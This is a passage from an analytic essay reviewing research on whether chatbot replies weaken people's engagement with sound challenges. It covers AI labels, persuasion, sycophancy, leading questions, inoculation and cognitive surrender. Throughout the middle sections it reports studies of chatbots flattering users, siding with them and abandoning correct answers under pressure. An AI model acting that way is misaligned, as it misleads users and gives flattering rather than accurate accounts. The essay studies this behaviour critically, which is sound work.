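Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek tested how 2,061 participants reacted to the label "AI". Participants read a message that argued against their own position, such as a case against vaccination for someone in favour of it. The researchers wrote the messages and told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. In the first two experiments, people were more receptive when they thought the message came from AI. In the third, they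 were more willing to share it and to look for more information about the opposing arguments. In the fourth, they felt less hostile towards the other side. Participants considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

This seems to be the opposite of suppression, because the AI label made people more open to a challenge. Their willingness to look for more information is especially encouraging, since it is closer to critical engagement than a change of opinion would be. But the same advantage could work against a challenge that comes from a human. Tormala suggests that people dismiss opponents because they assume they are biased and out to win. The teacher may see her colleague that way and the chatbot as neutral, so she may be more inclined to trust the chatbot's reply than her colleague's challenge before she has considered either. The experiments didn't test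 this, since each participant saw one message from one source. Tormala also points out that they didn't test whether people were more open to accurate messages than to inaccurate ones.

Other studies have not found that an AI label makes people more receptive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policy moved opinion by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as human-written moved opinion about one point more than those labelled as AI-written, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral found that people trusted identical search results slightly less when they believed AI had produced them, though this result did not hold in one of their statistical checks. By contrast, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people in online debates moved further towards their opponent's view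 when they thought the opponent was an AI. However, they guessed after the debate, and being persuaded may have led them to think their opponent was an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against an AI advantage. The researchers recruited 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had most of them talk with the chatbot Claude about a conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion.

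The size of that gap may be misleading. Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. The chatbot also wrote in a deliberately human style, which may have seemed odd coming from an AI. In an earlier experiment, Boissin and colleagues used the same method on conspiracy theories in general and found no meaningful difference between the labels.

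The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek mainly asked how open people felt to the other side, and someone can listen more willingly without changing their mind. Subject and timing could also matter, since people may be warier of AI on health questions, or may have become warier of it in general. AI sources have no fixed advantage, since in both the study most favourable to AI and the one least favourable, people responded better to whichever source they considered more neutral.

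### Warning people about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, changed how neutral an AI seemed without changing what it was trying to do. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, under instructions not to invent evidence. Beforehand, participants saw one of the following:

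- no warning
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed
- a similar warning with added details, and a photograph, linking OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman to that party

With no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was 23% smaller (0.93 points) after the milder partisan warning and 28% smaller (0.86 points) after the stronger one. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% of those given no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those given the stronger warning.

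In their preprint, DiGiuseppe and Robison estimated the general warning's effect at 0.03 points, well within chance. Telling people in the conspiracy experiments that the AI aimed to persuade them had made no clear difference either. One possible reason is that people can't tell from a general warning which claims to discount, whereas a warning that a source leans left shows them where to be careful. If so, the small print under most chatbots, which says only that the AI can make mistakes, may also have little effect.

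Most of the AI's effect remained even with the stronger warning. But neutrality may account for more than a quarter of its persuasiveness, because the warning didn't convince everyone that ChatGPT was biased, and some people who got no warning already thought it was.

The stronger warning also led people to write more and argue back more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed the AI. But arguing back is not the same as critical engagement, so this does not show that the warning cures suppression. DiGiuseppe and Robison think that the warning made people defend their party's side. A person can write three combative messages without checking the evidence against their view. The AI was defending the consensus among economists, so if they are right, the warning helped people resist a sound challenge.

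The details about Altman were all true. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers could make the same company look hostile to either party by choosing which donation to mention. So a warning about bias can mislead through its choice of facts, like the reply about the supplement.

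### When neutrality is a good reason for trust

A neutral source deserves extra trust when its neutrality affects what it would have told you. A salesman's praise for a car means little because he would have praised it anyway. A mechanic who often tells customers not to buy is worth listening to when she says yes. In terms of probability, hearing a source defend your view should change your odds of being right as follows:

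*odds afterwards = odds before × P(defends your view if you are right) ÷ P(defends your view if you are wrong)*

Suppose the teacher thinks there is a 50% chance that she is right about homework. If the chatbot defends users' views 90% of the time when they are right and 70% of the time when they are wrong, its support should raise her confidence only to 56%. If it defended mistaken views just 30% of the time, its support could raise her confidence to 75%. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of the chatbot's support depends on how readily it would have told her she was wrong. A calm tone and the absence of a personal stake are only rough clues to that.

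It also matters what the source is neutral about. The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were about political parties, and a chatbot could be even-handed between Democrats and Republicans while still favouring the user. The teacher needed a source that was neutral between her and her colleague. She could have tested for this by opening a new chat, presenting her colleague's position as her own, and seeing whether the chatbot defended that too.

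## When the AI takes the user's side

Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a large-scale version of this swap in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing the same personal quarrel from opposite sides, and counted how often it told both people they were in the right. With no special instructions, the model did so for 25% of the pairs. Telling it to put accuracy ahead of agreement reduced this to 19%, and telling it to put agreement first raised it to 63%.

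So this chatbot didn't simply back whoever was typing, but it backed both sides often enough to make its support less informative. The second premise claims more than this. It says that the replies people get mostly favour either the view they already hold or the majority view. Leaving the majority view aside for now, a reply can favour the user for three reasons:

- The model leans towards the user unprompted.
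- The user's wording invites agreement.
- The user asks the AI to rebut the challenge.

An AI is being sycophantic only when it favours the user's side without being prompted to. A company could train sycophancy away completely, and people would still get favourable replies because of how they asked or what they asked for.

### Agreement that nobody asked for

The most widely reported measurements come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts:

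- 3,027 requests for personal advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were at fault (the researchers took only posts whose author lost the vote)
- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature

Another model then judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done. The 11 models affirmed 51% of the Reddit authors and 47% of the harmful actions. On the advice requests, human advisers affirmed users 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did.

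The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, so the 49% figure can't be a relative increase. It seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. If so, the models affirmed roughly 87% of the advice requests. But the rates leave out replies that didn't take a clear position, and a typical model took a clear position in only 885 of its 3,027 advice replies.

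Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how an AI's agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. The agreeing AI in that experiment affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems do. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things.

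| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences between people who got agreement and people who got criticism were smallest for real conflicts, where people could draw on their own memories. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either judgement, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had got agreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had got criticism.

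Cheng and colleagues report, as an exploratory result, that the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. This is the result most relevant to suppression because, in a quarrel, the other person's perspective is what challenges the user's view. Users who got these replies therefore had less help in considering it. Yet participants often called the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair".

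The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure, because no participant got a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that in one experiment the researchers told the comparison AI to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would turn to an adviser like that outside an experiment. Tappin adds that the humans in the 49% comparison were mostly strangers on the internet, and that friends and spouses may take a person's side at least as readily as an AI does.

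This objection matters because the definition of suppression compares what people do after an AI reply with what they would have done without it. Without a chatbot, the teacher might have taken her colleague's objection to a friend who also sets homework and heard much the same reply. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but says that questions remain about their methods and interpretation.

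Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect in politics. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that talking to an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeing one did the reverse. A third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated chatbots that supplied facts from those that only validated or disagreed. The researchers concluded that the attitude shifts came from one-sided facts, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the earlier evidence that facts account for most of the persuasion, and it suggests that a reply without compliments would keep most of its effect on opinion.

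In these experiments, the researchers told the chatbots which side to take. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested what ChatGPT and Grok do without such instructions. Language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views.

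This is the best support so far for the premise as applied to factual disputes. However, the users were simulated, and a model playing a partisan may hint at its politics more clearly than a real person would. A reply can also move towards a user's view without endorsing it.

Real users may reveal more about themselves to chatbots over time. Researchers at Penn State and MIT followed 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them or mirror their views in long conversations. The teacher's chatbot might have stored details from earlier lesson plans showing that she sets homework every week, so her opinion could affect the reply even if she didn't mention it.

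Unprompted agreement probably comes in part from training on people's preferences. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, describes two pieces of evidence. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that people tended to prefer answers that matched their views, and sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Barnes had predicted something close to this, though OpenAI's reversal shows that a company can also see flattery as a fault.

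### Questions that lean towards an answer

The teacher could get a one-sided reply even from a model with no tendency to flatter. If she asks for "benefits of homework for young children", a relevant answer will list benefits. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) studied this in 21 experiments with search engines and chatbots. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, Urminsky distinguishes it from a filter bubble, in which a platform chooses what to show users based on what it has learned about them. A slanted question can produce a one-sided answer even if the system knows nothing about the user.

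Leung and Urminsky first asked 768 people to rate their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and crime, and to write a search term for each. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way. People's terms tended slightly towards what they already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). The link was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had picked their term to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

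In a later experiment, 774 people read one of two ChatGPT answers to opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Although the answers also mentioned the other side, people's beliefs afterwards differed by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, depending on which answer they had read. In the matching Google experiments, the gap was 1.39 standard deviations for nuclear energy and 0.29 for crime, so ChatGPT's answers were not consistently more or less one-sided than search results. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

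These experiments assigned people a slanted query, whereas most people choose more neutral ones. The effect was much smaller when 751 people researched caffeine, some with their own search terms and the rest with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those using their own terms, people whose beliefs differed by one point before searching differed by 0.64 points on average afterwards, and the slant of the terms accounted for only 0.045 of those 0.64 points. Among those using the balanced term, the difference afterwards was 0.55 points, so people mostly held on to their views even with balanced results.

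Other evidence suggests that only a minority of questions are leading. In a study described in snurb.info's notes on a conference talk, people watched a one-sided video in favour of nuclear power, which left many of them angry or alarmed, and then put questions to ChatGPT. About half of their first prompts were neutral, and only a small share asked for arguments for or against, even though the viewers had good reason to want them.

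People can also invite agreement by revealing what they think of the work they want judged. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without the remark "I really like" it. When the two sets of feedback differed in tone, the feedback given after the remark was more positive 95% of the time. Telling the model to prioritize accuracy reduced this to 65%. A teacher who pastes in her colleague's objection and adds that she finds it unconvincing may also be inviting the AI to agree with her.

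Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies. Asking people to run a second search didn't help, but asking them beforehand to imagine what the opposite search would have shown roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks. In the last experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities and got an answer of about 250 words. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer covering several perspectives. People who got the broader answer viewed ageing more positively, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

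That last result is encouraging because it suggests that a chatbot can show people the other side without annoying them. It doesn't show that their beliefs became more accurate, and a chatbot that always gives both sides would create false balance wherever one side has much better evidence.

### Asking for a rebuttal

A user can also ask the AI to write a reply that proves her colleague wrong. The reply will favour her, but it isn't sycophantic, because the AI has done what she asked. An AI that writes a rebuttal on request will defend her view whether she is right or wrong, so the two probabilities in the odds formula for neutral sources are about equal. The evidence in the rebuttal should therefore affect her confidence, but the fact that the AI defended her should not.

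She may find this hard to keep in mind after reading a confident rebuttal. Psychologists described a further risk long before chatbots. In the early 1960s William McGuire developed inoculation theory, which proposed that hearing a weak argument against a belief, together with a refutation, prepares people to resist stronger arguments, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body to fight off the real one.

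He and his colleagues tested this on beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing your teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments supporting the belief, while others read weak objections to it and refutations of them. Later, everyone read a strong attack on the belief. Those who had seen objections refuted held on to it better than those who had read only supporting arguments. They were also more resistant to objections that the refutations had not covered.

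McGuire thought that inoculation worked in two ways. The weak objection showed people that their belief was open to attack, which gave them a reason to defend it, and the refutation showed them how. Neither effect depends on whether the belief is true. Public health campaigns now use inoculation to protect people against misinformation, but the same method could make the teacher more resistant to a sound objection.

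Suppose the teacher tells the chatbot that her colleague "thinks homework is useless" and asks for a rebuttal. The chatbot can easily refute this because it is a much weaker claim than the one her colleague made. When the colleague later explains that the research mostly followed teenagers, the teacher may feel she has already heard the argument and knows what is wrong with it. An AI could make this common by producing such rebuttals on demand, particularly if it attacks straw men, as Barnes feared.

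This may not happen often. McGuire chose beliefs that people had never had to defend, whereas a teacher who has argued about homework for years may learn little from another refutation. Inoculated people may also think harder about a new objection, even if they are mainly looking for its flaws. None of the AI experiments described here had an AI refute a weak objection before presenting people with a sound one, so the claim about chatbots is a prediction from the theory.

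### Agreement and disagreement may not cancel out

People may take an AI's agreement at face value and look for reasons to dismiss its disagreement. If so, an AI that agreed with them half the time and disagreed half the time would still make them more confident overall, because agreement would raise their confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

If an AI's agreement raises people's confidence more than its disagreement lowers it, even an impartial AI could make people overconfident. For example, if each agreement added five points to a person's confidence in an opinion and each disagreement took away one, someone who checked twenty opinions with an AI that agreed with ten of them would gain an average of two points per opinion, whatever the opinions' merits.

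The evidence for such an imbalance is mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeing chatbots reduced certainty. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot: the default, one told to prioritize accuracy, and two told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. But confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy version, compared with 4% for the default, so some people did take its criticism seriously. The overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

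The same study found what Naveed and Fain call an accuracy-approval gap. People gave the accuracy-minded version 3.7 out of 5 for trust and 3.8 for satisfaction, compared with 4.3 and 4.4 for the default. They also rated it less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. The agreeable versions scored no better than the default on any of these measures. If this holds more widely, companies gain little by making chatbots more flattering but risk complaints if they make them less flattering.

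According to Lee, 438 people in Hall and Hart's experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts more fully and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot affected enjoyment and engagement in much the same way as the validating one.

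Of all the experiments on agreement, this one comes closest to measuring critical engagement. It suggests that people who use ordinary chatbots put in about as little thought as they would with one designed to validate them. But length and elaboration don't show whether people examined the challenge fairly or defended themselves at greater length. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the challenging chatbot may have made people think more than usual, rather than the validating one making them think less.

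People may dislike a challenging AI partly because of its manner. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, so they can't say which of the two lowered the ratings of their accuracy-minded version. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which a chatbot challenged 1,035 Americans on deeply held political positions. One version was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged their view, and a third also paraphrased their words and asked questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme and more intellectually humble.

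People may even be more open to a challenge from an AI than from a person. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants talked to an AI that tried to change their minds, and some believed it was a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade, and that arguing gives them new reasons for their original view. When participants learned that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when they got a single message they couldn't reply to, which is closer to what happened to the teacher.

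### From personal quarrels to questions of fact

Almost all the evidence on how agreement affects people concerns relationships or politics. The teacher's dispute was about research, where someone can check whether a reply is wrong. Cheng and colleagues distinguish agreement with a factual claim from social sycophancy, their term for affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. Someone who asks whether they were right to ignore a friend has more pride at stake than someone asking about caffeine, and the model has no settled answer to give.

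Chatbots seem to resist pressure from users better on plain facts, though results vary widely with the test. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which users repeated the same falsehood throughout a conversation. The seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies. Naveed and Fain used harder questions, designed to tempt people into common misconceptions, and had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer. By the end, the default chatbot was right on 60% of the questions and the accuracy-focused version on 82%. The two were about equally accurate on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the default chatbot's lower score came from giving in to the user.

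A report on climate information by UNESCO and University College London found that 15 models each abandoned a significant share of their correct answers when the researchers objected, usually at the first objection. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way, and stopped correcting Illingworth, who had claimed to be a scientist. The sample is too small to rank the three, but the test shows how a user could unintentionally push a chatbot into dropping a correct reply that sided with the challenger. Friendliness may make this worse. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) warns that warmer chatbots are more likely to validate a user's incorrect beliefs, particularly when the user seems vulnerable.

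All of these tests count an AI as sycophantic when it endorses something false. The teacher's reply would pass because everything in it was true. But an AI can also favour a user by choosing which true findings to mention and how confidently to state them, as the chatbots in *AI Pandering* did when they expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. An AI can do this more easily when the evidence is mixed, as it is on homework for seven-year-olds, than when the answer is settled. Low rates of agreement with falsehoods therefore offer only limited reassurance that AI replies don't suppress sound challenges, many of which concern evidence that is incomplete or doesn't quite apply.

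None of these studies tested the premise directly. To do that, researchers would have to give chatbots sound objections to research-based beliefs, tell them which side the user is on, and count how often they concede that the objection has merit. The nearest evidence suggests that ordinary chatbots lean towards the user on personal matters, and probably on contested political questions too. The claim that they "mostly" take the user's side is well supported only for replies that take a clear side.

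In experiments where AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and talked them out of economic ideas that most economists reject, the researchers had told the AI to argue against the participants. These experiments show that people will listen to an AI that disagrees with them, but not how often an ordinary chatbot will disagree. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If that is right, AI should side with users least often when they reject a well-established finding and most often when experts have no clear position.

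Instructions can also change how much a chatbot agrees. Lee describes a study by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech, who simulated 1,280 conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user led to 74% fewer replies that affirmed a delusion. The study involved no real users, and delusions are easier to recognize than a gap in the evidence on homework. A chatbot with that instruction might still have defended the teacher, because her belief would not have looked mistaken.

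## Whether a convincing answer ends the user's own thinking

If the chatbot does defend the teacher, she might check whether the six studies cover children as young as hers. Or she might stop there, either because chatbots have a good record on questions like this or because the reply is convincing and she has lessons to plan. Premise 3 is that people examine a challenge less after such a reply, and premise 4 is that this happens even when the challenge is sound. Separating people who stop for a good reason from people who stop without one would help test both premises.

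### Three ways to rely on an AI

Someone who relies on an AI may be doing any of these:

- **Cognitive offloading** is handing over a task while still judging the result. A shopkeeper adds up the day's takings on a calculator but would notice a total ten times too high.
- **Reasonable deference** is accepting an answer because the source has a good record on that kind of question. Most people treat weather forecasts this way.
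- **Cognitive surrender** is adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They call it "not inherently irrational", since it can make sense to follow a system that is statistically better than you. Surrender can overlap with reasonable deference, because surrender is about how little a person thinks about an answer and deference is about why they accept it.

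The line between offloading work and handing over judgement is blurry in practice. A doctor who asks a chatbot for the ten most relevant trials of a drug, and then reads all ten, appears to be offloading work. But if the answer depends on which trials are included, she has let the chatbot make the most important judgement. She is still judging the result only if she would notice that an important trial was missing.

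Offloading is just as hard to distinguish from deference when a man has an AI translate his landlord's letter from a language he can't read. He has handed over a task, but he is mostly deferring, because he can judge little more than whether the translation makes sense.

A woman whose chatbot has been right about hundreds of spreadsheet formulas might cross the line from deference to surrender when she accepts its verdict on a colleague's objection without a second thought. The chatbot's track record is for a different kind of question. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that people often take success in one area as evidence of broader competence. This inference works fairly well for judging humans, whose abilities tend to carry over between tasks, but it can mislead people about AI.

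### How often people follow wrong answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

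In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They chose to consult it on just over half of the puzzles.

Shaw and Nave then pooled all the cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People followed it in 73.2% of them. In another 19.7% they overruled it and got the right answer, and in the remaining 7.1% they overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong. Conditions changed these shares:

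| | Followed the wrong answer | Overruled it and were right | Overruled it and were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| Rewards and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |
| 30-second limit | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |

The 73.2% figure counts only answers, so it doesn't measure how many people stopped thinking. Someone who worked carefully through the assistant's explanation and was fooled by it counts as having surrendered. Shaw and Nave also use the label "offloading" when people correctly overruled the assistant, although someone who rejects an answer and works out a better one has delegated hardly any of the thinking.

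Many of these people would have been wrong without the assistant too, because its wrong answer was the one most likely to occur to them. In the first experiment, a faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it affected only the puzzles where people consulted it, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. By this rough estimate, the assistant caused an error only about 27% of the time people consulted it, even though they followed its wrong answer about 80% of the time.

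Even so, if those who consulted the assistant would otherwise have done about as well as people working alone, they missed more than half of the answers they would have gotten right.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers to 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time.

Rewards and feedback helped people reject the AI's wrong answers. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They overruled 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for those without rewards or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just warier. Shaw and Nave always gave the rewards and feedback together, so it isn't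 clear which one mattered. The teacher would get no reward for being right about homework, and nobody would tell her that evening if she was wrong.

In the second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). However, those who rejected the advice were less likely to find the right answer under the limit.

The odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were about half as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking, and more than four times as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI. Neither result shows causation, and in the first two experiments enjoyment of thinking did not reliably predict whether people followed the assistant once they had consulted it.

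### Why a puzzle is a poor model of a dispute

Each puzzle has one right answer, so the researchers could tell exactly when following the AI was a mistake. There is no answer key for whether homework helps seven-year-olds. The teacher might turn out to be right about homework and still have made a mistake in how she treated her colleague's objection when she dropped it.

People also have little attachment to their answer to a puzzle about the price of a ball. Someone defending a view they have taught for years may check an AI's reply more carefully, or may welcome a favourable one and check it less. The experiments can't show which is more common.

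The errors also differed in kind. Anyone could expose the faulty assistant's wrong answer with a little arithmetic, but the reply to the teacher contained no false statement. To find the problem, she needed to ask which children the studies had followed, and nothing in the reply prompted her to.

Nobody in the puzzle experiments raised an objection. The closest thing to a sound challenge was a participant's own reasoning, which may never have started once the assistant had answered.

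### Fewer people admit that they don't know

People examine an objection only if they think the question might still be open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested something close to this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because their AI model almost always got these questions wrong.

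In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%. One experiment measured people's confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

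Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether relying on it was sensible depends on what participants knew, and they may have expected the AI to be right. In some versions, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so anyone who thought the AI was right more than half the time should have answered.

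With no money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI must have led some people to abandon answers they already knew or could have worked out. Money helped a little when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs before every question. Those with AI then asked for its advice less often and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41% under the same payoffs.

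This and the right answers that people lost in the puzzle experiments are some of the best available support for premise 4. In both cases, people had good reasons of their own to doubt the AI, or could have found them, and often went with the AI anyway. Neither case shows that they would treat another person's sound objection the same way. Users don't have to come up with a colleague's objection themselves, and some may take it more seriously than their own hunch.

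### What people take away from an AI's answer

A person could accept an AI's answer and still learn from it how to judge the next question. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this over four weeks with 67 people in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with an image, were real or fabricated. They then discussed these items with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and afterward judged new items alone.

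The conversations raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points, but they don't seem to have taught people how to spot fabricated news on their own. People's accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

On the new items that people judged alone after talking to the AI, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from people getting worse at spotting fabricated items. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so it's unclear whether AI eroded people's judgement, or whether they were tired or bored by the last session or the items were harder. The study is stronger evidence that people failed to improve than that they got worse.

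Some participants thought they had improved. The researchers classified 18 of the 67 as having begun sceptical of the AI and gradually come to trust it. One of the 18 said at the end that the AI had taught him to cross-check sources.

In an exploratory analysis, people whose AI asked more guiding questions were later better at spotting fabricated items on their own, though they did slightly worse during the conversations. The researchers tested many such correlations in a small group, so the result is at most a lead for further research.

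Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, studied learning more generally, in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of them, participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either ChatGPT or ordinary Google results, then wrote advice to a friend. ChatGPT users felt they had learned less. They also put less effort into the advice, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

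Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given people less information, and the difference remained. It also remained when everyone used Google but some got its AI summary and others the standard links. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad suggests that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine information themselves. Adding web links to the AI's answers did not help, because people who had a summary had little motivation to read the sources.

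PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The gap between AI summaries and web search might be smaller among people who badly need to know the answer, although later experiments found it even on topics that mattered to participants personally.

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found no such disadvantage. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two political issues, such as immigration or climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements before and after the research. It increased their agreement with the true statements and reduced their agreement with the false ones, by almost exactly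 the same amount in both groups.

A second experiment with 1,711 people compared standard GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs. The instructions made no measurable difference to people's knowledge, which is encouraging because the study covered contested political issues and one version was deliberately sycophantic.

The chatbot users in the first experiment didn't rush either. They spent an average of 17.9 minutes on the two issues, compared with 19.8 for people using search. But they were following instructions to research the issues, whereas the teacher can stop reading whenever she feels satisfied. The search engines may also have shown some people AI summaries, which would make the two groups more alike.

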